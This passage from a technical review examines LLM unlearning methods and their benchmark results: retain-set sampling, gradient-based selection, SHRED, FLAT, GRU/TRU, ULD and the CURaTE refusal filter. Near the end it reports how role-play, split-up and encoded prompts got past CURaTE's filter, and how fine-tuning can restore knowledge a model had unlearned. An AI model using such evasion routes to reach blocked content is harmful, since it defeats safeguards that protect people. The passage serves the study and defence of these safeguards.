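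The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the questions, including the test set, then unlearned for four epochs. Forgetting is one minus the average of three measures of how well the model still gives the forget answers. Utility combines the same measures on 738 test questions about related people, related subjects and general knowledge. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.30 on forgetting and 0.73 on utility. Each cell below gives forgetting, then utility, and higher is better for both.

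| Schedule | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, fixed | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 0.71 |
| One-to-one, random | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| Cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| Modular | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* concludes that one-to-one sampling is ineffective, but comparing methods at equal numbers of epochs mostly compares amounts of training. Over four epochs, the one-to-one runs showed each forget question four times, while the cyclic run showed each about 74 times. The models in the first two rows had barely begun to forget. According to a footnote in the paper, DPO reached 0.79 on forgetting and 0.78 on utility after 100 epochs of random one-to-one sampling, or 9,800 pairs. Cyclic sampling reached 0.70 and 0.80 with 7,204 pairs. One-to-one sampling therefore works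 if training lasts long enough, and it can still draw on the whole retain pool if the pairs are drawn at random.

The modular and cyclic schedules use about the same number of pairs, so comparing them is fairer. Modular sampling forgot more with DPO at almost the same utility. With gradient difference, it kept more utility but forgot less, and with NPO the two schedules nearly tied. The researchers suggest that related pairs give more consistent gradients. Modular sampling also repeats a person's forget questions more often if that person has more retain questions, so some targets get more unlearning than others. The results have no error bars.

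Modular sampling requires matching each forget example to its own neighbours, but according to the paper, such a match may not exist where entities overlap. For hazardous biology, a developer might pair a paper in the forget set with a harmless one on the same organism or technique. Peleg and colleagues found some benefit from pairing by question form, but neither study tested pairing on scientific text.

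### Several neighbour sets at once

The same paper argues for mixing neighbour sets. Direct neighbours are things linked to the person, such as a birthplace, and indirect neighbours are other people in the same profession. All runs in the next table used the cyclic schedule, and the cells again give forgetting and utility.

| Retain data | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbours | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
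| Indirect neighbours | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.74 |
| Whole retain pool | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |

The equal mixture is weak support for the argument. It gave higher utility than both single sets only with DPO, and there the model forgot much less than with indirect neighbours alone. The whole pool is stronger support because, with every method, it improved forgetting or utility compared with indirect neighbours alone and worsened the other score by at most 0.01.

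Size confounds the comparison, because the direct set had 657 questions and the indirect set had 1,437, with the same 293 general-knowledge questions in both. Under cyclic sampling, a larger retain set also means more training. The run that used gradient difference with direct neighbours had the fewest updates and still lost more than half of its utility, so too much training is an unlikely cause. Its retain set was small, narrow or both, and left much of the test material unprotected.

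Indirect neighbours did well here, although the same kind of data (domain neighbours) was a poor choice in Chang and Lee's experiments. The larger number of examples seems a simpler explanation than the wording of the questions. The researchers asked for questions worded like the forget questions, which might have helped, but the average similarity was only 40%, the level at which Chang and Lee count two questions as different.

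Some models had higher utility after unlearning, rising from 0.73 to as high as 0.80. All three methods used next-token training on the retain questions, so part of the gain probably comes from new learning, which could hide damage elsewhere. The paper's general exam can't show that damage because the model scored only 12.4% on it before unlearning. For this exam, the paper cites MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score around 10%.

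### Choosing examples by their gradients

In the work described so far, the developer knows what to forget and which examples are related to it. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a deployed model has produced something unwanted and the developer has only that output and the training data. Its method, RASLIK, finds both the forget set and the retain set.

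1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the unwanted output, and on each training example.
2. Compress each gradient to k numbers by taking its dot product with k random vectors of +1s and −1s, then shuffle the numbers and scale them to length 1.
3. Take the dot product of each compressed training gradient with the compressed gradient of the output. This estimates the cosine of the angle between the two full gradients, with a variance of about 1/k.
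4. Use the examples with the highest scores as the forget set and those with the lowest as the retain set.

The retain examples are therefore those whose gradients point most nearly opposite to the target's. To see what this does, let $g_y$ be the gradient of the unwanted output and $g_x$ that of a training example. A small gradient ascent step of size η changes the loss on the training example by about

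$$\Delta \ell(x) \approx \eta \, g_x \cdot g_y$$

Suppose $g_y$ is (1, 0), a neighbour's gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and another example's is (−0.6, 0.8). A forgetting step of 0.1 along $g_y$ raises the loss on the neighbour by 0.06 and lowers it on the other example by 0.06. RASLIK ranks the other example higher as retain data, even though forgetting already lowers its loss. Training on that example also moves the weights partly in the forgetting direction, so the forget and retain losses reinforce each other.

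This is nearly the opposite of choosing neighbours for the retain set because unlearning would damage them. The neighbour in this example has a high score, so RASLIK might put it in the forget set. A question about Nelson Mandela's date of birth could join one about J. K. Rowling's in the forget set, since similarly worded questions tend to have similar gradients. The method reduces conflict between the two losses, but it does not identify the knowledge most at risk from unlearning.

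Liu and colleagues tested it on two models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, which they had fine-tuned on one of two datasets. In the first, 5,000 of 57,000 instructions begin with "Howdy!" and have science-fiction answers, which the model must unlearn. In the second, the model must unlearn 2,000 questions about a virtual world among 20,000 ordinary instructions. They unlearned with gradient ascent and either a next-token or a KL retain loss.

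One comparison isolates the choice of retain data by pairing RASLIK's forget set with either RASLIK's retain set or a random one. The scores measure word overlap with the reference answers, so they should be low on forget questions and high on retain questions.

| Target and model | Retain loss | Forget, random | Forget, selected | Retain, random | Retain, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, OLMo | Next-token | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.511 | 0.555 |
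| Trigger, OLMo | KL | 0.265 | 0.246 | 0.561 | 0.572 |
| Trigger, Pythia | Next-token | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| Trigger, Pythia | KL | 0.137 | 0.117 | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| Virtual world, OLMo | Next-token | 0.199 | 0.176 | 0.299 | 0.272 |
| Virtual world, OLMo | KL | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.277 | 0.251 |
| Virtual world, Pythia | Next-token | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| Virtual world, Pythia | KL | 0.141 | 0.160 | 0.204 | 0.247 |

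Selected retain data improved forgetting in seven of the eight settings but retention in only five. This fits the geometry, in which these examples help the forget loss more reliably than they protect other knowledge. Both scores improved in four settings, though in one of those neither improved by more than 0.002.

The differences may also be smaller than the noise. Liu and colleagues report results twice for the trigger experiment on Pythia with next-token training. When they chose both sets from the true labels, the retain score was 0.207 in one table and 0.147 in the other. That gap is larger than any difference in retention in the table above, though the settings may have differed. Replacing half of the labelled forget set with unrelated examples hardly changed the result (0.079 and 0.149, against 0.084 and 0.147), so gradient ascent may have damaged Pythia regardless of the text used.

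Despite the abstract's claim that RASLIK consistently outperforms even selection by true labels, it scored better on both forgetting and retention in only one of the eight settings. In the other seven, it scored better on one and worse on the other.

Searching a whole pretraining corpus would also take a very large amount of compute. With compression, each comparison takes little compute, but the search still needs a gradient for every candidate and compares each one with the target. The search is practical for tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples.

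### Treating nearby and distant examples separately

RASLIK avoids retain examples that conflict with forgetting. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps those examples but uses them later. It divides the retain data into an adjacent set, closely related to the target, and a remote set with everything else. Its experiments all use classifiers, mostly for images, so they are only indirect evidence about models that generate text.

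The first phase raises the loss on the forget set and uses only the remote set for protection. It minimises

$$-L_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{rem}}(\theta) - L_{\text{rem}}(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{\mu}{2}\big(L_{\text{rem}}(\theta) - L_{\text{rem}}(\theta_0)\big)^2$$

where $L_f$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set, $L_{\text{rem}}$ is the loss on the remote set and $\theta_0$ is the original model. The weight λ starts at zero and changes after every step by μ times the current rise in remote loss. With μ = 10, the value in the experiments, a rise of 0.05 adds 0.5 to λ. The developer therefore sets a limit on damage and lets training find the weight, which avoids the search over fixed weights that RA² needs.

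This phase usually harms the adjacent set. The second phase repairs it by training on adjacent examples, after removing from each update the part that would change the forget loss or the remote loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{adj}} - \mathrm{Proj}_V \nabla L_{\text{adj}}\big), \qquad V = \mathrm{span}\{\nabla \tilde{L}_f,\ \nabla L_{\text{rem}}\}$$

Holding only the average forget loss steady was not enough. Suppose two forget examples each have a loss of 5. If repair changes these losses to 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model has relearned the first example. Cheng and colleagues therefore define $\tilde{L}_f$ as a mixture of the average loss and the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the old and new sets of losses. To compute this distance, they sort both sets, pair them in order and take the root mean square of the differences. In this example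 the distance is 4.9, so $\tilde{L}_f$ changes even though the average does not.

In one experiment, an image classifier had to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish. The adjacent set contained four other kinds of fish, and the remote set 95 other classes. In another, a text classifier had to unlearn treating toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal, which it had learned from wrong labels. The adjacent set contained non-toxic comments about the same group. The table gives test accuracy, which should be low on the forget set and high elsewhere.

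| Method | Fish, forget | Fish, adjacent | Fish, remote | Comments, forget | Comments, adjacent | Comments, remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% | 78.1% | 95.5% | 85.6% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% | 57.7% | 90.7% | 80.0% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% | 39.5% | 64.6% | 75.7% |
| GDR | 8.7% | 22.3% | 79.9% | 19.8% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Two-phase | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 14.3% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

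DELETE relies on distillation, and GDR corrects conflicting gradients. On the fish task, DELETE left the model almost unable to recognize the other fish. Its average accuracy over all 99 retained classes would still be about 78.9%, only 2 points below the two-phase method's. Averaging would hide the loss here, as it did at tier 0 in SUITE.

The two-phase method's lead is large on the fish images but small on the comments, where GDR came within 2 points of it on the adjacent set and varied by about 5 points between runs. On photographs of faces, the method lowered accuracy on the adjacent set from 89.9% to 75.1%, and the model still recognised 25.5% of the forget set. The distance term also lowers accuracy on the other fish. Without it, that accuracy was 87.0%, about 9 points higher, but accuracy on the forget set was about 14%.

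Ko and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned language model on harmless questions brought back harmful answers. The projection in the second phase could help, since it is meant to prevent such a return. But it holds the forget loss steady only to a first approximation and only on the supplied forget examples. Unlike a classifier, which forgets by changing a label, a language model can express the same hazardous fact in many ways, including some that the forget set doesn't contain.

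The method also requires someone to separate adjacent from remote examples. The fish experiment used the dataset's own categories, but for a field such as virology the developer would have to sort the papers. If a closely related paper ends up in the remote set, the first phase trains the model to retain it while forgetting the target, so the two losses conflict. If an unrelated paper ends up in the adjacent set, the first phase may damage knowledge it could have protected, which the second phase then has to repair. Labeling uncertain papers as adjacent therefore seems safer, as long as the remote set stays broad.

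## Methods that need little or no retain data

The choices described so far, from the corpus to the training schedule, depend on having suitable text to retain, which developers often lack. The original training data may be private, too large to store or held by someone else, which is why Wang, Liu and colleagues build an approximate retain set for UUE. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats a deployed model's training corpus as inaccessible and the retain set as optional.

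Retain data also take time to collect. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) points out that a model keeps exposing sensitive information while the developer prepares and runs the unlearning. A retain set can be a poor sample of the knowledge the model should keep. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that TOFU's retain set covers only other fictitious authors, although the aim is to preserve knowledge of the humanities, the sciences and the world in general.

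A *retain-free method* needs another way to protect what the model should keep. One option is to have the model write the missing text, as MAGE does when it recovers a target's neighbours by prompting. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes another method of this kind, Smooth Gradient Ascent, which trains on forget data together with normal data that the model generates. The methods below instead use the forget text itself, prepared answers, or a second model, or they leave the weights unchanged, though some of them still use retain data.

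### How SHRED works

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) observe in *SHRED* that a forget passage is mostly ordinary language. A sentence about an author's birthday contains a name and a date, but also words such as "was born on". Even after a model has memorised the sentence, the date is usually harder for it to predict than the surrounding words. SHRED unlearns the tokens that are hardest to predict and aims to preserve the model's other predictions.

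1. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads a forget passage and gives a probability for each token that follows. SHRED ignores the question, or the opening of a document, because tokens there are hard to predict only for lack of context.
2. It sorts the remaining positions by the probability of the actual token and marks the lowest half as forget positions. The developer can change this share, P.
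3. At each forget position, it sets the logit (raw score) of the actual token to minus infinity. The token's probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities grow to fill the gap. At all other positions, the teacher's predictions stay as they were.
4. It trains the model to match these edited predictions at every position, using only the K likeliest tokens to save memory.

Training a model on its own earlier predictions is known as self-distillation. Leaving out the restriction to K tokens, the loss is

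$$L_{\text{SHRED}}(\theta) = \sum_{x \in D_f} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $q_t$ is the edited prediction at position t. Suppose the teacher gives "June" a probability of 60%, "March" 20%, and "August" and "May" 10% each. If the memorised date is in June, the target becomes 50% for "March" and 25% each for the other two. A second variant is for cases where the model must also forget reworded versions of the fact. It also removes the likeliest tokens until they account for 90% of the probability, which in this example leaves only "May".

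With the first variant, the loss at a forget position starts at −log(1 − p), where p is the teacher's probability for the removed token. That is 0.92 in the example. The loss reaches zero once the model assigns the token no probability, so it has a lower bound, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. This may explain why utility stayed within 0.02 over tens of thousands of extra training steps on TOFU.

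(The published description seems to contain a slip. It leaves the removed token out of both distributions before comparing them, in which case they would match from the start and the model would forget nothing. The code presumably keeps the token in the model's distribution.)

The untouched positions act like a KL retain loss computed on the forget text. Hu and colleagues varied P, the share of positions changed, from 10% to 100%. At 10%, the model kept most of its utility but forgot little. At 100%, with no untouched positions left, the trade-off was worse than at 50% or 75%. However, a fixed share can remove ordinary language along with the target information. If a 20-token answer contains one four-token date, P = 50% removes the date and six tokens of ordinary language.

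### Results against methods with retain data

Hu and colleagues compared SHRED with older methods on TOFU's 10% forget set, MUSE, RWKU and Hubble, a suite of models for studying memorisation. Every method except SHRED and gradient ascent also trained on retain data. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model, and CEU is a cross-entropy method. Each cell in the table gives the forget score, then the utility score. Forget scores should be low, or close to the retrained model's where there is one, and utility should be high.

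| Method | TOFU | MUSE Books | RWKU | Hubble facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – / 0.63 | 0.594 / 0.669 | 80.1 / 63.5 | 1.000 / 0.501 |
| Retrained model | – / 0.61 | 0.289 / 0.745 | – | 0.119 / 0.515 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.181 / 0.454 | 0.030 / 0.196 | 8.1 / 24.5 | 0.394 / 0.503 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 / 0.625 | 0.219 / 0.372 | 9.2 / 28.0 | 0.988 / 0.500 |
| NPO | 0.294 / 0.557 | 0.250 / 0.446 | 50.6 / 60.5 | 0.964 / 0.503 |
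| SimNPO | 0.663 / 0.613 | 0.298 / 0.512 | 54.9 / 60.5 | 0.835 / 0.499 |
| RMU | 0.823 / 0.608 | 0.002 / 0.000 | 35.0 / 46.5 | 0.850 / 0.509 |
| CEU | 0.002 / 0.636 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 26.5 / 58.2 | 0.430 / 0.501 |
| SHRED | 0.055 / 0.637 | 0.237 / 0.519 | 27.7 / 56.5 | 0.113 / 0.512 |

SHRED is the only method with reasonable scores in every column. Its clearest advantage is on the Hubble facts, where it forgot roughly as much as the retrained model and far more than any other method. On RWKU, CEU forgot slightly more than SHRED and kept more utility, so the results don't support Hu and colleagues' claim that SHRED has a better trade-off on all four benchmarks. On a second Hubble test, with literary text, plain gradient ascent scored exactly the same as SHRED. There was little to forget in that test, since the forget score was 0.197 before unlearning and 0.169 after retraining.

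SHRED did less well at protecting nearby knowledge. On MUSE News, it reproduced the forget articles about as rarely as the retrained model, but its score on the articles to keep fell from 0.552 to 0.389. On TOFU, its average score was higher, but the separate scores show a similar loss. The first three rows below give the probability of the correct answer.

| Test | Before | CEU | Gradient difference | SHRED |
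|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other fictional authors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Overall utility | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to recovered knowledge. They say fine-tuning on TOFU had suppressed what the model knew about real people and places, and unlearning the fictional authors restored some of it. The gains probably won't carry over to a deployed model that never went through such fine-tuning, because it would have no suppressed knowledge to recover. The loss on the other fictional authors is more relevant, because they are the neighbours that a retain set would normally cover. RWKU also has questions about neighbouring people, but the reported utility score excludes them.

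SHRED's forgetting was fairly durable. After Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned TOFU models on 40 of the forgotten questions for 200 steps, the forget score rose by 0.67 with RMU, 0.47 with NPO and 0.15 with SHRED. A model retrained without the forget set gained 0.05, so only the other 0.10 of SHRED's increase seems to reflect knowledge that it had not removed.

The method saves the work of collecting data, but training is still slow. Runs on the 8-billion-parameter models took 16 to 36 hours on one GPU, too long for an urgent request.

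### Does the WMDP corpus teach the WMDP questions?

SHRED can remove only what the forget text contains, and when the target is a whole domain, the forget text is only a sample of it. Hu and colleagues therefore checked how much the WMDP forget corpus overlaps with the test questions.

For each question, they searched the forget corpus for words of at least seven characters from the correct answer, excluding common words. The corpus contained at least one of these words for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions but only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

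Many of the matches were accidental. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity questions that had a match and found only one where the corpus contained something close to the answer. A question about Windows passwords matched a passage on graphics memory because both contained the word "special". Another, on protecting a program's return address, matched a passage about the hardware addresses of network devices.

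From this they estimate that a model could learn the answers to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions from the corpus. The estimate is very rough, because one genuine match out of five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. Also, a fifth of 46% is 9%, slightly below their range. The 46% may not be the upper bound they call it, because their search would miss an answer whose important words are all short. They did not inspect the biology matches.

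Even so, the overlap affects how to interpret a WMDP score. Zephyr-7B answers about 44% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, 19 points above chance. Suppose it does equally well on the questions that the corpus covers and on the rest. Reducing only the covered questions to chance would then lower the total by

$$0.461 \times 19 \approx 8.8 \text{ points}$$

if the corpus covers 46.1% of them, and by 2 to 3 points if it covers 10% to 15%. SHRED lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. In the original WMDP experiments, RMU lowered it by almost 16, so RMU probably also removed answers that its forget text never taught.

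Hu and colleagues conclude that RMU disrupts reasoning across the whole field and damages knowledge outside the corpus. RMU's 20-point loss on MMLU's computer security questions fits that conclusion. If they are right, the MMLU scores of two methods are hard to compare when one has a much lower WMDP score, because part of that lower score may come from the same broad damage. Raising SHRED's learning rate to push the cybersecurity score down further also made its MMLU score collapse.

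A developer may still want broad removal, as Li and colleagues did when they designed WMDP. SHRED isn't suited to that task, and Hu and colleagues treat WMDP as outside SHRED's scope. They tested only the cybersecurity half of WMDP, where the overlap was lowest.

### Giving the model another answer

FLAT, from *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with only Forget Data* (2024), needs neither retain data nor a frozen copy of the model. It pairs each forget question with a prepared answer, such as a refusal or an irrelevant reply, and trains the model towards that answer and away from the original one. *GUARD* (2025) gives the loss as

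$$L_{\text{FLAT}} = -g^*\big(P(x_f, y_e; \theta)\big) + f^*\Big(g^*\big(P(x_f, y_f; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

where $x_f$ is the forget question, $y_e$ the prepared answer and $y_f$ the answer to forget. P is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer. The functions g\* and f\* depend on which measure of the difference between the two answers the developer chooses.

In a simplified version where both functions return their input unchanged, the loss is the probability of the forget answer minus that of the prepared answer. If these probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.8. If training changes them to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss falls to −0.5. It cannot fall below −1, whereas the loss in gradient ascent can decrease without limit.

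However, the loss does not measure knowledge outside the forget set, so a model that refused every question would score as well as one that refused only the forget questions. When Chang and Lee trained models to refuse the forget questions without using retain data, utility on similar questions fell by more than 70%.

FLAT seems to have avoided this problem on TOFU, where Lizzo and Heck found almost no change in utility. But their utility score is an average, so a drop in performance on the remaining fictional authors could have gone unnoticed, as nearly happened with SHRED.

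### Unlearning selected tokens

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, also unlearn only part of each forget passage. Their method, selective unlearning, chooses which tokens to unlearn by comparing two assistant models, for example one trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain data. If the first assigns an author's birth year a probability of 0.9 and the second assigns it 0.05, the year is specific to the forget set. Both would assign a high probability to "was", so the method does not unlearn that word.

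The method then applies gradient ascent to the selected tokens and those close to them, and next-token training to the whole retain set. It therefore uses retain data twice, to train an assistant and to compute the retain loss. The assistants can be small. Simple tables of word-sequence frequencies, which took up about 20 megabytes, worked about as well as 7-billion-parameter models.

Selective unlearning had a modest benefit. On MUSE News, it lowered the score on retained knowledge from 0.55 to 0.20, while gradient difference lowered it to 0.17. NPO with next-token training kept 0.30 but still scored 0.37 on the forget questions, compared with 0.01 for selective unlearning. On TOFU's 10% forget set, selective unlearning scored 0.44 or 0.48 on the remaining authors, depending on the type of assistant, compared with 0.39 for gradient difference. Its scores on real authors were slightly lower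 than those of gradient difference.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) limits the changes to selected layers instead of selected tokens. It too adds a retain loss, because changing a few layers can still affect everything the model does.

### GRU and its retain-free version

GRU (gradient rectified unlearning) limits the direction of each update. At every step, it compares the gradient of the forget loss, $g_u$, with the gradient of the loss on a batch of retain data, $g_r$. If their dot product is negative, the step would raise the retain loss, so GRU removes the part responsible:

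$$\tilde{g}_u = g_u - \frac{g_u \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

With $g_u$ = (1, −0.5) and $g_r$ = (0, 1), the dot product is −0.5 and the corrected gradient is (1, 0). A small step using this corrected gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged. Because a single batch gives a noisy estimate of $g_r$, Wang, Wang and colleagues use a running average over recent batches and cap the length of each update.

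GRU therefore depends on retain data as much as an ordinary retain loss does. It also protects the retain set only on average, since $g_r$ is one direction for the whole set. The researchers acknowledge that the method relies on the quality of the retain data.

The correction improved existing methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. With gradient ascent on 5% of TOFU, for example, the logarithm of forget quality rose from −16.93 to −3.52, where 0 is a perfect match with the retrained model. The WMDP runs had only 20 steps of 32 examples each, so at most 640 forget passages represented the domain. The main measure of retention in these runs was the overall MMLU score, which can hide damage to nearby subjects.

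The same paper offers a retain-free version, TRU (task vector rectified unlearning), which corrects each task vector before subtracting it from the weights.

1. Fine-tune the original model on one forget example, or a small batch, and record the change in the weights as the task vector T.
2. Compute the gradient g of the next-token loss on all the other forget examples.
3. If subtracting T would make the model worse at those other examples, remove the part of T responsible.
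4. Scale the corrected vector to length 1, then repeat for every example.
5. Average the vectors and subtract a multiple of the average from the original weights.

The third step uses

$$\tilde{T} = T + \frac{\max(-\,T \cdot g,\, 0)}{\|g\|^2}\, g$$

(The published formula adds a multiple of T instead of g, which would only change the vector's length, so it is probably a misprint.)

The rationale for protecting examples that the model must also forget is that they share general language and structure worth keeping, while each has its own facts to remove. The table compares TRU with NPO when neither uses retain data. Each cell gives the logarithm of forget quality, followed by utility.

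| Model and forget set | Before unlearning | NPO | TRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 5% | −28.84 / 0.52 | −11.91 / 0.36 | −9.04 / 0.40 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | −40.52 / 0.52 | −15.76 / 0.33 | −13.04 / 0.36 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | −32.13 / 0.63 | −10.91 / 0.49 | −7.34 / 0.53 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | −48.59 / 0.63 | −8.70 / 0.29 | −4.92 / 0.47 |

TRU beat NPO on both scores in all four settings but still lost 16% to 31% of the original utility. Its forget quality also stayed far below 0.1 (about −2.3 on this scale), the threshold Lizzo and Heck count as success.

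### Subtracting what a small model has learned

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, were early critics of retain sets that are too small to represent a model's knowledge. In one of their examples, a model made to forget Isaac Newton could still give Aristotle's birthplace, because Aristotle was in the retain data, but could no longer give the birthplace of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who was missing from it.

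Their method, ULD (unlearning from logit difference), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small assistant to remember the forget documents. When the system writes, it subtracts the assistant's scores for the possible next tokens from the original model's:

$$z = z_{\text{original}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{assistant}}$$

If a question is about Newton, both models give "physicist" a high score, and the subtraction lowers it. For a question about Aristotle, the assistant should score every token equally, so the subtraction changes nothing. Merchant and Levy's correction works similarly but uses two small models.

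Ji and colleagues build the assistant from the first 8 of Llama-2's 32 layers and train only about 20 million added weights. They still use retain documents, to train the assistant to score all tokens equally on text outside the forget set. They argue that gaps in this data matter less than usual, because an assistant that has never learned about Hinton has nothing to subtract. That is plausible for facts, but on a question unlike any in its training data, the assistant could still score some wordings or answer formats higher than others.

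The TOFU results suggest that some of this interference occurs. In the table, retained overlap measures how closely answers about the remaining authors match the correct answers.

| Forget set | Forget quality | Utility | Retained overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.62 | 98.3 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 93.4 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

Utility stayed at its original value, which Ji and colleagues present as a loss of 0%. But at the largest size, overlap on the remaining authors fell about 12 points from its original 98.2. This was still much better than NPO with next-token training, which ended at 41.1.

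Ji and colleagues added false versions of the forget facts to the assistant's retain data so that the assistant would learn only the true ones. With the original forget data, this raised overlap on the remaining authors from 34.1 to 84.1. So ULD needs less broad retain data but depends heavily on well-chosen examples near the target.

### Blocking answers at the time of use

Like Merchant and Levy's correction, ULD only blocks the knowledge and leaves it in the original model's weights. SHRED, FLAT and TRU do change the weights, but relearning tests show that this alone doesn't prove removal. Blocking may be enough for a company that answers deletion requests through its own service, but it is not enough for hazardous knowledge in a model that people can download.

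CURaTE also blocks answers. Bae and colleagues train a separate model, with about 109 million parameters, that turns a sentence into a vector. They do this before any forget request arrives, using 6,000 general questions. For each question, a language model writes a paraphrase and a question that looks similar but has a different answer. Training brings the vectors of questions with the same meaning together and pushes those of the look-alikes apart:

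$$L = \frac{1}{2|T|} \sum_{(q,q',y)\in T} \Big[ y\, d(q,q')^2 + (1-y)\max\big(0,\; m - d(q,q')\big)^2 \Big]$$

Here T is a batch of question pairs, and y is 1 for a pair with the same meaning and 0 for a look-alike pair. The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and m, set to 0.5, is how far apart the look-alikes need to be.

CURaTE handles forget requests without training. It stores each request as a vector, compares each new prompt with all the stored vectors, and refuses to answer if the prompt's similarity to the closest one exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. On a benchmark of private facts about real people, adding a group of requests took 0.04 seconds, while methods that change the weights took about 3 to 5 minutes. CURaTE added 0.01 seconds to each prompt.

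Leaving the weights unchanged removes the need for most retain data. The look-alike questions replace the rest by teaching the system what an unlearning request does not cover, much as syntactic neighbours do in a retain set. When Bae and colleagues used random questions instead, the share of refusals that were correct fell from 90% to 58%.

Bae and colleagues also tested the finished system on new look-alikes, harmless questions that resemble forget questions. For a forget question about EU countries with oil reserves, they asked about EU countries known for wine. On TOFU, the look-alike score hardly changed (0.597 against 0.599 for the original model), and neither did the score for the remaining authors. On TruthfulQA, the look-alike score fell from 0.701 to 0.593, even though the system did not change the model. A filter can therefore cause over-forgetting by refusing questions that the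 model could still answer. They did not test forget-adjacent questions, where a harmless question comes with text about the target.

More requests could make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each stored request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of blocking an unrelated question, independently of the others. With 2,427 requests, the number of questions in the largest forget set that Bae and colleagues used, the system would wrongly refuse about 2.4% of unrelated questions. With 100,000 requests, it would refuse about 63%. Bae and colleagues say that thousands or millions of requests need further testing. When they measured search speed with a million stored vectors, an approximate search took 115 milliseconds instead of 623, but it found only about 79% of the ten closest vectors, so it could also miss some requests.

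People can also get around the filter. At a threshold of 0.8, CURaTE caught 78% of prompts that asked the model to play a role and 41% of those that split a request into pieces. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised these rates to 96% and over 65%, at the risk of more false refusals. CURaTE caught far fewer encoded prompts. The best threshold also varied between benchmarks, so a developer tuning it still needs examples of questions the model should answer.

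### Lists of items and whole domains

Few of these methods have been tested on a target as broad as a scientific field. The table gives the largest forget set for each method in the experiments described here. FLAT's entry comes from Lizzo and Heck's tests.

| Method | Trains on retain data | Largest forget set | Whole domain | Nearby knowledge measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRED | No | 1,000 WMDP cybersecurity documents; otherwise 4,000 biographies of 200 people | Only in a side test | On TOFU and MUSE |
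| FLAT | No | 400 TOFU questions | No | Only within an average |
| Selective unlearning | Yes | MUSE News, 0.8 million tokens | No | Yes |
| GRU | Yes | Up to 640 WMDP passages | Yes | On TOFU and MUSE |
| TRU | No | 400 TOFU questions | No | Only within an average |
| ULD | Yes | 400 passages of Harry Potter, about 205,000 tokens | No | On TOFU |
| CURaTE | No | 2,427 science questions | No | Yes |

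Bae and colleagues tested CURaTE's forgetting of biology, physics, chemistry and economics questions with paraphrases of the questions they had stored. The result shows that the system recognises a stored question when it is reworded, but not that it would block questions across a whole domain. A new biology question may not resemble any stored one closely enough to be blocked.

SHRED and TRU have a different problem, because both take their retain signal from the forget text. TOFU's forget questions share little except grammar and format, which the model should keep, but hazardous biology papers also share the principles and techniques of their field. TRU might preserve that shared knowledge, because it protects whatever helps the model predict the other forget examples. SHRED might preserve technical terms that are easy to predict from their context.

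SHRED's batch-size results point to the same tension. The method kept more utility on TOFU when it trained on one or two examples at a time than when it trained on 40. Hu and colleagues suggest that large batches push the model to change features that the forget examples share, which damages general ability. But when the target is a domain, the model should forget some of those shared features.

WMDP biology would be a fairer test of SHRED than cybersecurity, because almost all of the biology answers share some vocabulary with the forget corpus. Scoring virology and general biology separately could also show whether the predictable words in hazardous papers protect the model's knowledge of harmless biology.
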